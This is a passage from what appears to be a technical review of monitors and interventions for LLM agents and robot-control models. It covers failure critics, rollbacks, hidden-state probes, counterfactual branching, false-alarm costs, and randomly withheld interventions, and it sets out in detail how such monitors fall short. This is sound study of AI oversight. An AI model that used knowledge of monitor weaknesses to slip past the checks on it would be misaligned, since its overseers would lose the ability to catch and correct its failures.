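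The gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld is also uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.014 comes from a one-sided test of the best of four variants, and correcting for the four comparisons raises it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as an indication of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate of its size.

They trace every disruption to runs that the agent alone would have finished correctly within its first two steps. One question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the answer at once, but the critic intervened and Qwen started a search. The search set off another intervention, and Qwen eventually ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer in 3.3% of its HotpotQA runs without interventions and in 46.1% with them.

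The researchers therefore recommend never intervening in the first two steps. But waiting can also remove the benefit. When they allowed only late interventions on ALFWorld, Qwen's success rate was 4.3% with rollbacks and 5.8% with warnings, no better than the 5.8% it achieved without intervention.

The content of the message also matters. When the agent's own model replaced the standard warning with an explanation it wrote, Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. *RIPPLE* (2026), a study of coding agents, compared several critiques inserted at the same point in a run. Compared with no critique, one that diagnosed the problem and suggested what to do raised recovery by 23.1 points. A generic critique of the same length raised it by 2.2 points, and one that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2.

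### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues advise developers to run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before they turn on a critic. Their own pilot tested rollback with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks. It produced the recovery rate of 12% and disruption rate of 56% given earlier, which put the break-even failure rate at 82%. Qwen alone failed 89% of the time, so the expected change in the success rate is

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

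or about 4.5 points.

These percentages fit 150 pairs of runs, three for each task. Qwen alone would then have succeeded in 16 runs. With the critic, it lost 9 of those successes and gained 16 new ones, a net gain of 7 runs, or 4.7 points. The difference from 4.5 is due to rounding.

The recovery and disruption rates come from the same runs as the gain, so the condition holds whenever recoveries outnumber disruptions, and the calculation doesn't really predict anything. A real test would compare the pilot with results on a larger set of tasks. In the full evaluation of 202 tasks, rollback gained 1.1 points with recalibrated probabilities and 2.1 with raw ones. The effect was positive, as in the pilot, but less than half as large.

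The paper also explains the ALFWorld gains by saying that d/r is below 1 there. The ratio is 0.56 when calculated from counts (9/16), but about 4.7 when calculated from rates (56%/12%). This matters because the paper advises developers not to intervene mid-run when d/r is above 1. A developer who applied that rule to the pilot's rates would reject the intervention that the pilot's results supported.

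Fifty tasks are too few to confirm a gain this small. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur 23% of the time, and that figure assumes the 150 pairs are independent, although each task appears three times. The disruption rate is based on only 16 successes, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 33% and 77%. Detecting a gain of 4.7 points when a sixth of outcomes change takes about 600 independent pairs, according to the earlier sample-size formula.

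The same agent's results can also differ this much from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve coding agent configurations ten times on the same 500 tasks. Success rates for the same configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. On 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points, as large as the pilot's gain. Averaging over three runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

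A small pilot is much better at detecting large losses. MiniMax lost at least 25.5 points on HotpotQA, and if a third of its outcomes changed, about 40 tasks would be enough to detect a loss that large. Vasudev and colleagues see detecting such losses as the pilot's main use. They also warn that the rates measured in the pilot probably don't transfer to other kinds of task.

### What a better critic could change

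Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on how the agent responds to being corrected, and that the critic's accuracy is secondary. To support this, they trained a critic with 14 billion parameters in four ways, but didn't use it to intervene. Its AUROC was at most 0.927, slightly below the small critic's 0.936, so this experiment can't show what a more accurate critic would achieve.

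Their analysis of perfect prediction is more informative. Like the perfect gate in the steering trials, a perfect critic keeps every recovery and causes no disruptions. Per 100 tasks, its gain over the agent alone is therefore the number of recoveries, and its gain over the real critic is the number of disruptions. The table applies this to rollback on HotpotQA with recalibrated probabilities.

| Model | Alone | Real critic | Perfect prediction | Recoveries per 100 tasks | Disruptions per 100 tasks |
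|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 4.0 | 29.5 |

An appendix instead lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax across HotpotQA and GAIA. These nearly equal counts can't be right if its success rate fell by more than 25 points on both benchmarks, so it is safer to rely on the success rates.

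Perfect prediction would raise success by only 4 to 8 points over the agent alone, but by 6 to 30 points over the agent with the real critic. A better critic could therefore prevent a lot of harm, but this kind of rollback can't add much to what the agent achieves by itself.

The paper's recovery and disruption rates depend on both the critic and the agent, so they can't be used to evaluate either one separately. For example, halving the false alarms would halve the disruptions even if the agent responded to each false alarm as before. At the same recovery rate, Qwen and GLM would break even with about a quarter fewer false alarms, and MiniMax with about 86% fewer.

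The critic raised many false alarms, although its AUROC on Qwen's held-out runs was 0.98. In one run through 100 HotpotQA tasks, Qwen alone solved 58, and the critic intervened at least three times on 78. It therefore interrupted at least 36 of the 58 tasks that Qwen solved alone, a per-task false-alarm rate of at least 62%.

The critic's high scores on hard tasks may largely explain that AUROC, a problem that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found in other failure predictors. The 1,372 held-out examples came from only 21 tasks. Vasudev and colleagues also tested whether the critic could identify the successful run in a pair from the same task. It did so in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. Nineteen cases are very few, but the total of 9 correct is about what guessing would produce.

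The researchers also compared the critic with random interventions at the same rate. Qwen solved 49.0% of HotpotQA tasks with random interventions and 51.0% with the critic, a difference well within the noise. They infer that the interventions cause most of the harm. But we would also expect this result from a critic that is barely better than chance at picking which runs to interrupt. The study shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful critic, but it doesn't test a critic that is accurate when it intervenes.

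There is good evidence that the agent's response matters too. With raw probabilities, the critic intervened about 2.5 times per task for GLM and 2.8 times for MiniMax. With rollback, GLM's success rate on HotpotQA didn't change, but MiniMax's fell by 26 points. The critic was less accurate for MiniMax (AUROC of 0.90 versus 0.97 for GLM), but this hardly seems enough to explain the gap.

Perfect prediction is also impossible when outcomes depend on chance. Choosing the better of two finished runs raised success by 11 points for Qwen and MiniMax and by 6.7 for GLM. If neither of those runs involved the critic, rerunning Qwen without it would turn about 11 failures per 100 tasks into successes, and about as many successes into failures. Qwen's and GLM's recoveries and disruptions are no more frequent than such reruns would produce, so chance could account for all of them. Only MiniMax's disruptions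 are clearly more frequent. The study matched the random seeds of paired runs, but the runs can't stay aligned once an intervention changes the text.

### Doubt at wrong and sound steps

Theron measured the response to correct and false alarms separately by choosing where to intervene instead of letting a monitor decide. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved maths problems in numbered steps and stated their confidence after each one. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each solution. Theron checked 30 solutions without seeing Claude's answers and reached the same result on 28.

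Theron cut off each selected solution just after the wrong step, set the stated confidence to either 10% or 95%, and had the model continue eight times. Theron also ran this test at correct steps in correct solutions to measure the effect of a false alarm. The models received either a standard prompt or one that told them to recheck earlier steps whenever their stated confidence was below 50%. The table shows the difference in the share of correct final answers when the stated confidence was set to 10% rather than 95%.

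| Model and prompt | Gain at wrong steps | Loss at sound steps | Minimum precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 6.3 points | 3.5 points | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, recheck | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recheck | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B, standard | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B, recheck | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4, standard | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% |
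| Phi-4, recheck | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |

With the standard prompt, doubt at a wrong step raised the share of correct answers by up to 22.5 points, and the recheck prompt increased this gain to 35.0. But doubt at a sound step lowered the share by up to 22.8 points, because the models often reconsidered their work whether or not it contained a mistake. With the recheck prompt, Llama reconsidered its work in 92% of continuations from both wrong and sound steps.

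The minimum precision limits how many false alarms are acceptable on each model. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong and a probe detects 80% of them. With the recheck prompt, the probe would do more good than harm at false-alarm rates below about 11% on Qwen and about 1% on Mistral.

Some of these minimums are uncertain. The lowest, for Phi-4, is based on 25 wrong steps and 18 sound ones, and its loss of 9.1 points at sound steps could be due to chance. The baseline also sets the model's confidence figure to 95% instead of leaving the model alone. With the standard prompt, Llama corrected 13.4% of the errors when it kept its original confidence figures, but 10.6% when Theron set the figure to 95%. Using the original figures as the baseline for errors would raise Llama's minimum precision from 56% to about 64%. Theron didn't test the original figures at sound steps, so the loss there might change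 too.

All the problems were ones the model solved between 15% and 85% of the time. Doubt may do less damage on easier problems, and it can't help with problems the model can't solve.

Repeated checks increase the loss from false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate per step, five sound steps before the error give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Theron counts this as an extra loss of 22.6 points, but many solutions survive a false alarm. Even at Llama's loss of 22.8 points per false alarm, the average loss would be only about 5 points.

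Theron concludes that detecting errors is the bottleneck, almost the opposite of what Vasudev and colleagues conclude. The models' stated confidence averaged between 95% and 99.9% at the first wrong step. Its AUROC for distinguishing wrong steps from sound ones at the same position was between 0.50 and 0.56, so it would make a very poor monitor. But even with the doubt placed right after the first error, the models reached the correct answer less than 40% of the time, so better detection would still leave many errors uncorrected.

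Some errors also need no intervention. *When to Intervene?* (He, Zhang and Li, 2026) recorded 725 errors from which agents recovered by themselves, often within a few steps. Even a correct alarm on one of these errors would trigger a needless intervention.

### Separating the trigger from the response

To find out whether to improve a monitor or its intervention, researchers need to change one while keeping the other fixed. Few studies do this. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, examined 33 comparisons in which agents carried out whole tasks with and without a changed decision rule or response. Only nine clearly kept the response the same. They picked the comparisons by hand, so the proportion may not be typical of the field.

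*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) calculates that, with the same monitor at 90% accuracy in predicting failure, restarting flagged runs can change the success rate by anything from −5 to +35 percentage points, depending on how often the new runs succeed. These figures fit a case where 50 of 100 runs would fail, and the monitor flags 45 of those failures and 5 of the 50 successes. Restarting the 50 flagged runs gives up 5 successes, so the net change is −5 if no restart succeeds and +35 if 40 of them (80%) do.

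*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) provides a real example with coding agents. When the monitor predicts failure, the system starts a new run with access to the edits from the old one. Zhang and Chang report that this raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, a gain of 5.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 7.6). When the new run had no access to the edits, the success rate was only 66.8%. The agent failed only about a third of the time without the monitor, so intervention can also help agents that usually succeed.

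Changing the trigger can matter just as much. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the effect of restarting the same runs at different points. Expected success rose from 44% to 57% with restarts at points where repeated runs had shown that a fresh attempt was better. It fell by 3 to 8 points with restarts where language models located the error. A live monitor wouldn't have the repeated runs, so the 13-point gain is a target rather than a result developers can expect.

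*Outcome Monitors* (2026), by Panthi and Abdelfattah, tests whether the timing of a monitor's warnings affects task completion. The monitor detects tool calls that fail without an error message, then gives the agent a warning and information about how to recover. The full system raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test on 114 runs, Panthi and Abdelfattah gave agents the same generic warning at different times. Agents completed 33 runs when the warning came right after a detected failure, 32 when it came at the next result that looked normal, and 46 when it came after every tool result.

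The exact timing of the warnings made no measurable difference, although the test could have missed an effect of up to about 18 points. Information about how to recover clearly helped, raising completions from 30 to 43 out of 114 when every tool result carried a warning. The placebo warned agents in the same runs as the real monitor, so it couldn't test whether the monitor flags the right runs. Testing that would require a comparison with the same number of warnings in randomly chosen runs.

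## Branching from saved states to value each alarm

Paired runs measure recoveries and disruptions over whole tasks, but they can't measure the value of a single alarm, because two runs of the same task may already differ before the monitor fires, and a monitor may intervene several times in one run. Counterfactual branching avoids both problems by restoring the exact state in which a monitor could act and continuing from it several times, with and without the intervention.

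### What a log leaves out

Suppose a monitor flags 100 runs, the system retries them all, and 40 succeed. The log doesn't show how those runs would have ended without the retry. If 30 would have succeeded anyway, the retries added 10 successes, but if 55 would have, the retries lost 15.

Comparing flagged runs with unflagged ones doesn't show how the flagged runs would have ended without intervention, because the monitor flagged them for looking worse. If the system intervenes on every score above a fixed threshold, there are also no similar runs left alone to compare them with. When a monitor only watches, its log records how runs end without intervention, but not what an intervention would have achieved.

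A gate trained on such a log can inherit the assumptions of the gate that produced it. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can use extra computation to try out several actions before choosing one. Developers often trigger this when the model's next-token probabilities show high uncertainty. The researchers compared the ranking of states by uncertainty with their ranking by benefit from the extra computation. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, the correlation was 0.43 for Llama-3.1 and −0.16 for Phi-3.5.

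A log of only high-uncertainty states could hardly reveal such a reversal. The researchers therefore chose states by coin flip, regardless of uncertainty, and ran each forward with and without the extra computation. On benchmarks where the signal was strong, using it in the wrong direction cut the success rate by 23 to 37 points.

### One state, several continuations

The procedure has six steps:

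1. Run the agent without interventions and save its complete state wherever a monitor could act. This includes the conversation, any files and the state of any simulated world.
2. Restore each saved state and check that it reproduces the original run.
3. Run each available action from that state to the end of the task. One of the actions is to do nothing.
4. Repeat each continuation with different random seeds and average the outcomes.
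5. Subtract the average outcome of doing nothing from the average outcome of intervening, including the costs of both.
6. If the results will train a gate, keep all states from one task on the same side of the split between training and test data.

The difference in step 5 is the value of intervening in that state. Its average over correct alarms estimates the benefit rL from the net-value formula, and its average over false alarms estimates −dc, where dc is the damage.

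The check in step 2 is needed because leaving a small detail out of the saved state can invalidate the comparison. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes branching in a physics simulator where some levels require two objects to stay in contact for a while. A snapshot that recorded every position but not how long the objects had been touching would restore a different problem. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) keep a restored run only if it matches the original step by step.

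One check may not be enough to confirm that saved states are restored correctly. In *RESCUE*, which evaluates monitors for robots, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) replayed 3,000 saved states and reproduced the robot's movements exactly every time. But a stricter test with the random noise turned off revealed a mismatch in the restored robots' observations on tasks with simulated sensor noise. They corrected the mismatch and reran the affected branches.

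For a model that only writes text, the prompt and the tokens so far are usually enough to restore a state. Activation steering complicates this because the model stores and reuses intermediate results for earlier tokens. If steering has altered some of those results, running the same text through the unsteered model gives different activations.

Repeated runs are necessary because chance can look like an effect of the intervention. Suppose a run succeeds half the time with or without the intervention. With one continuation for each action, the intervention will seem to rescue a quarter of the states and spoil another quarter. At least one of the two continuations will succeed in 75% of states, although no policy could do better than 50%. Anyone who uses the better continuation as the benchmark will exaggerate how far a policy falls short. The exaggeration cancels when researchers compare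 two policies on the same branches.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran four continuations per action from each state and increased this to 16 in doubtful cases. They counted a state as recoverable only if a cautious estimate of the success rate reached 50%, which requires at least ten successes in 16 continuations.

### Better calibration, same decisions

Zhang and colleagues used branching to test whether a better failure score leads to better decisions. Their agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempted the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. From each saved state, the researchers ran three options: let the agent continue, hand the task to the simulator's built-in expert planner, or quit. A success scored 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with 0.05 subtracted for a handoff and 0.01 for each further step.

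They measured regret, the average gap between the value of the best branch and the value of the branch a policy chose. The main test had 26 runs, with 568 test states from 84 tasks. A policy that acted on predicted failure had a regret of 0.506, while one that predicted the results of the actions from features of the agent's history had a regret of 0.110. These features included the step number, the type of action and the agent's stated confidence, but no activations.

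The agent's stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.463 between predicted and observed rates. Platt scaling, a standard correction, reduced the gap to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 even after the researchers chose new thresholds. Platt scaling changes the confidence values but not their order, so a threshold can select only the same groups of states as before.

This is consistent with the earlier formula, which calculates a threshold from known costs and effects and does need calibrated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues instead chose thresholds by testing them on branches with known outcomes, so they didn't need the probabilities.

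The failure score also gave similar scores to states that needed different actions. Among states with a predicted failure probability above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% and quitting was the best choice in 48%. No threshold could separate the two groups, because they were mixed across the whole range of scores.

To test how much the training labels mattered, the researchers kept the features and learning method the same and changed only what the predictor learned to predict. The last row also needed a different decision rule because it has two predictions.

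| What the predictor learned | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail if it continued | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| The value of handing over minus the value of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| The value of handing over | 0.094 |
| The values of handing over and continuing, separately | 0.069 |

The third row has more regret than the fifth because of the option to quit. The difference between handing over and continuing is close to zero whether the agent and the expert would both succeed or both fail, but quitting is right only if both would fail.

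These results depend on a capable expert. When the researchers let the expert take only two or three steps before the episode ended, predicting the expert's success was no better than predicting the agent's failure. Only the predictor with two separate values still improved on the failure score. The gains were also much smaller on other benchmarks. Regret fell by 0.076 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, by 0.029 on school maths problems, and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, where the drop could be due to chance.

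A live test on 300 new ALFWorld tasks replaced the expert with GPT-5.4. The policy based on predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks and succeeded on 37%. The policy trained on branches handed over 35% and succeeded on 45%, compared with 40% when GPT-5.4 took over every task. However, failures were penalized so heavily that the branch-trained policy's average value was only 0.020, barely above the −0.010 that quitting after one step would have scored.

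### An outcome for every step

Zhang and colleagues chose a few states from each run. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, branched from every step except the last, so they could ask where in a run an intervention helps most. They call their monitor Value of Steering, but "steering" here means inserting a text message into the agent's context, not editing its activations directly.

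Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, worked on ALFWorld, on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and on WebShop, a simulated online store. Together they produced 1,864 runs. After each step, the researchers tried four kinds of message:

- Reflection: the agent's own model reviews its progress towards the goal.
- Critic feedback: a critic checks the work in a restored copy of the environment and suggests a corrected next step, or stays silent if it finds no mistake.
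- Help from a stronger model: DeepSeek-V4-Flash chooses the next action, and the agent carries it out.
- Guidance from memory: an adviser diagnoses the problem with the help of notes on failures in earlier training tasks.

The resulting table, called the stepwise outcome table, covers about 82,000 continuations. Each entry is the final score with one message added at one step, minus the score of the original run. A successful original run already has the full score, so any change is a loss. A message at a random step lowered the average score of successful AppWorld runs by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of message.

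The researchers then used the model's output probabilities to calculate 14 uncertainty signals for every step. Some measure the probability the model assigned to its own words, and others measure how widely it spread probability over alternatives. One signal, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its step was correct.

They ranked the 14 signals on AppWorld by how well each signal's average over a run separated failed runs from successful ones, and again by how well it picked out the steps within a failed run where a message would help. The rank correlation between the two was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen, so the best failure detectors were not the best guides to where a message would help. With only 14 signals, both figures are compatible with no relationship. They are good evidence against using failure detection to choose a signal for timing messages,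 but they don't show that good detectors are bad at timing.

P(True) is the clearest example. It was among the weakest failure detectors for Gemma, and for Qwen its AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than chance. Yet it was better than chance at finding helpful steps for both models and all four kinds of message. It was still a poor way to choose steps, since for guidance from memory the median correlation between its ranking of the steps in a run and their measured gains was only 0.15.

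In runs that a message could rescue, messages helped most in the middle of the run, while a judge usually placed the agent's first error in the last third. The best timing also varied with the kind of message. Rankings of a run's steps for different kinds of message had average correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19. Chance probably explains part of this variation, since the table has one continuation for each combination of step and message.

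### The value function and its limit

Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the entries in the table from all 14 signals and the step number:

V(t) = expected change in the final score from a message after step t

The monitor finds the step with the highest predicted value and inserts a message there if that value reaches a threshold. The message is always guidance from memory, because choosing among the four kinds of message gave no consistent improvement.

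The threshold limits how many successful runs the monitor disturbs. For a limit of 10%, the researchers took the highest predicted value in each successful training run, as in the earlier method for whole tasks, and set the threshold so that 10% of those values were at or above it. They chose a limit between 5% and 30% based on its score on the training runs. The monitor may disturb a different share of successful new runs, partly because the researchers retrained the predictor after setting the threshold.

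The monitor was tested both online, where it decides during the run, and offline, where it receives the finished run without the score and can go back to any step. Combining these two modes with three benchmarks and two models gives 12 settings. The final score improved in all 12, by an average of 7.8 points (median 5.1, range 1.0 to 25.9). The two settings with Qwen on ALFWorld account for almost half of the total gain.

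Some of the gain came from just running the agent again. Going back to the same step and continuing without a message sometimes changed the outcome, even though the models always chose their most likely next token. Subtracting this effect cut the offline gain for Gemma on ALFWorld from 10.7 points to 5.0, and turned the online gain of 1.1 points for Qwen on AppWorld into a loss of 0.1. The monitor was still better than five earlier uncertainty-based methods in 10 of the 12 settings.

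The comparison with failure labels is less clear than in the Zhang study. On AppWorld, Gemma scored 69.0% with no monitor, 69.3% with an offline monitor trained to predict failure, and 73.4% with an offline monitor trained on measured changes. With online monitors, the scores were 72.5% and 73.6% respectively. This 1.1-point gap is small, since the score with the second monitor typically varied by 1.8 points between test splits.

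The same approach could work with activations, by replacing the 14 signals with a probe's inputs and the messages with activation steering. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) takes a step in this direction by using activations to predict whether a steering attempt will succeed before the model writes the full answer.

### The price of a false alarm in RESCUE

*RESCUE* uses branching to evaluate monitors of robot-control models, including probes on hidden states. The researchers tested two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which take camera images and an instruction and output arm movements. In simulation, the models made 1,562 attempts at tasks such as moving objects, and 262 attempts failed. The researchers then ran 128,340 branches from 10,083 saved states.

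Whether an alarm comes too late depends on what the robot does next. From a saved state, the robot could either continue or follow a fixed recovery script that stops the arm, releases the object if necessary and pulls back before the model resumes. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus, the harder set of tasks. Only 14 of these failures included a state from which continuing would probably have succeeded, compared with 33 for the recovery script. On deliberately weakened versions of the model, however, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures, in one case from 50 to 43 out of 51.

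The researchers also calculated the value of a third response, which is to stop and start again. This doesn't rescue the current attempt. It only saves the time that the robot would have spent on a failing attempt before the time limit. A false alarm throws away an attempt that would have succeeded. Stopping therefore pays only if the false-alarm rate is below

f* = [p/(1 − p)] · d · S/K

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor catches, S is the time saved by stopping a failure early, and K is the time lost to a false alarm. Time is measured in resets, and the researchers assumed that a typical successful attempt takes a tenth as long as a reset.

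One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for a while. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor caught 87.9% of them. On average its alarm came at step 133 of 220, which saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets: 1 for the reset and 0.30 for completing the task afresh, minus 0.06 for the remaining steps of the interrupted attempt. The formula then gives

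f* = (0.137/0.863) × 0.879 × 0.09/1.24 ≈ 1.0%

The exact figure is 1.01%. The researchers had set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate on new attempts was 7.25%. Using the monitor required 0.08 more resets per completed task than never stopping. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have to keep its false-alarm rate to about 3% or less.

### Which monitors failed

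The monitor with the 7.25% false-alarm rate is a simple rule based on arm position, not a probe. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested two probes that read OpenVLA-OFT's hidden states, one of which accounts for the order of the states. The other monitors measured how jerky the commanded movements were and how much eight sampled actions differed from one another.

The researchers judged each monitor by five measures of detection and timing, including three versions of AUROC, and then by whether it made tasks cheaper than never intervening. On each measure, a monitor passed only if the whole 95% interval was on the favourable side. The table counts the passes across all the settings in which they tested each monitor.

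| Monitor | Approved by detection and timing measures | Approved by decision value |
|---|---|---|
| Time without progress | 13 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| Jerky movements | 13 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| Disagreement between samples | 5 of 5 | 0 of 1 |
| Hidden-state probe, order ignored | 15 of 15 | 0 of 3 |
| Hidden-state probe, order used | 15 of 15 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 61 of 75 | 0 of 15 |

The probes failed every test of decision value, even though they passed every conventional test. Their main problem was the threshold. On LIBERO-Plus, one probe had a target false-alarm rate of 5% but an actual rate of 26.5%, and it added about 0.50 resets per task.

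Although no monitor was approved, the probes had an estimated saving over never intervening in three of six evaluations on the weakened models, which failed more often. The largest saving was 0.04 resets, where 34% of attempts failed. The verdicts also overlap, because many use the same attempts, and each probe test had only three held-out base tasks.

A high AUROC was easy to get because every failure lasted until the time limit. Counting steps alone gave 1.000. When the researchers allowed only early scores, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

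Beating random alarms was also too easy a test. Five of the 15 results for real monitors were better than random alarms raised at the same rate, but a deliberately reversed version of the progress monitor also beat them in all four settings.

Changing the response to an alarm helped more than these measures would suggest. When alarms triggered the recovery script instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. But even with the script, no monitor was reliably better than never intervening on the two main LIBERO-Plus tests. The researchers also tried choosing thresholds to minimise cost, but in five of eight cases, the best threshold on the validation data raised no alarms on the test data.

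A monitor can become worthwhile when its alarms trigger a less disruptive intervention. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested household robots that plan a batch of movements in advance. The monitor compares the robot's observations with those predicted by a separate model, and an alarm makes the robot rewrite the rest of the batch. The success rate was 31.5% when the robot rewrote at alarms and 27.6% when it rewrote about as often at regular intervals. A false alarm in this system adds one round of planning instead of wasting a whole attempt.

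The cost model in *RESCUE* also assumes that a failure only wastes time. By the same formula, the progress monitor would break even if stopping at the alarm prevented damage worth about 0.6 resets per failure. The damage might easily exceed that if a robot breaks a glass when it fails, or if an agent deletes a customer's files.

### Computing costs and irreversible actions

The number of continuations is the number of states times the number of actions times the number of repeats. With 1,000 runs of 11 steps each, five actions (sending one of four messages or doing nothing) and eight repeats, this comes to 440,000 continuations. In the Zhang study, collecting outcomes for both continuing and handing over took about twice as long as collecting them only for continuing. When the researchers branched from the middle of tasks, each of the eight experimental runs took 4 to 17 hours, mostly because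 they had to replay everything up to the saved state.

Researchers can save compute by choosing which branches to run. Zhang and colleagues found that running a quarter of the extra branches, chosen where the predictor was least certain, gave 92% of the improvement from running all of them. To evaluate only an existing gate, researchers can branch from its alarms alone. For the 278 alarms in the first example, two actions with eight repeats each would take 4,448 continuations. These would show whether a higher threshold would be better, but not whether a lower one would, because none of them start from states below the current threshold.

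Branching also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classifies sending an email, posting in a public channel and deleting a file from someone else's server as irreversible, because the system that runs the agent can't undo them by itself. A simulator can restore a fake inbox, but it also has to simulate how people reply, and the accuracy of an alarm's measured value depends on how realistic those replies are.

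Safety tests need branches that can end in harm as well as in ordinary failure. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, provides a template. Branches from a risky decision can require approval, restrict what the agent may do or block the action, and the possible outcomes include refusing a legitimate request. The template also labels each branch as executed, validated or estimated. An estimated branch has a predicted outcome instead of an observed one, so researchers need to report how many branches they ran.

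An alarm's measured value also depends on what intervening is compared with. In the offline tests by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that continued without help never got help later. A real monitor can wait and intervene at the next step, and having that option is worth at least as much as never intervening. Comparing help now with no help at all can therefore make an early alarm look more valuable than it is. The measured values also apply to states the agent reached without earlier interventions, so a second alarm in the same run would need its own branches.

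### Withholding interventions at random

In live use, an operator can't run the same conversation twice with the same person. The closest substitute is to withhold a small share of interventions at random, for example by acting on each alarm with 95% probability. Because chance alone decides which alarms lead to an intervention, the difference in average outcomes between alarms that did and alarms that didn't estimates the average effect of intervening.

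Suppose a service raises 10,000 alarms and withholds the retry for 5% of them. If 70% of the 500 original answers and 74% of the 9,500 retried answers are correct, the estimated gain from retrying is 4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 8.1 points, so even 10,000 alarms may not be enough to show whether retrying helps. Withholding 20% of retries would narrow the interval to about 1.8 to 6.2 points, but four times as many users would miss a possibly better answer.

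The operator has to choose at random whether to intervene on each alarm and record the probability used. If that probability varies with the monitor's score, the analysis has to weight each outcome by one divided by the probability of the choice made. In a task with several alarms, making one random choice for the whole task measures the effect of having the gate. Randomizing only at the first alarm, then letting the system run normally, measures the effect of intervening on that alarm. Intervening at random in a few unflagged cases would also show what the monitor misses.

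This design uses real users and needs no simulator, unlike branching. But it estimates only averages over many alarms, and the operator must be able to observe the outcome. It suits retries, extra checks and warnings, where not intervening does little damage and nobody yet knows whether intervening helps.

Withholding interventions is much harder to justify for severe harms. Suppose a monitor blocks answers that could help someone make a weapon, and 1% of its 10,000 alarms are correct. Withholding 5% of the blocks would release about five dangerous answers. The operator would learn very little from five cases about how often blocking prevents harm, and might never find out what the users did with the answers.

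For such cases, the system can complete a blocked answer without sending it and have a judge rate how harmful it is. Similarly, an agent's blocked action can run in an isolated copy of its environment. Both methods show part of what would have happened without exposing anyone to it, but they don't show what the user would have done next.
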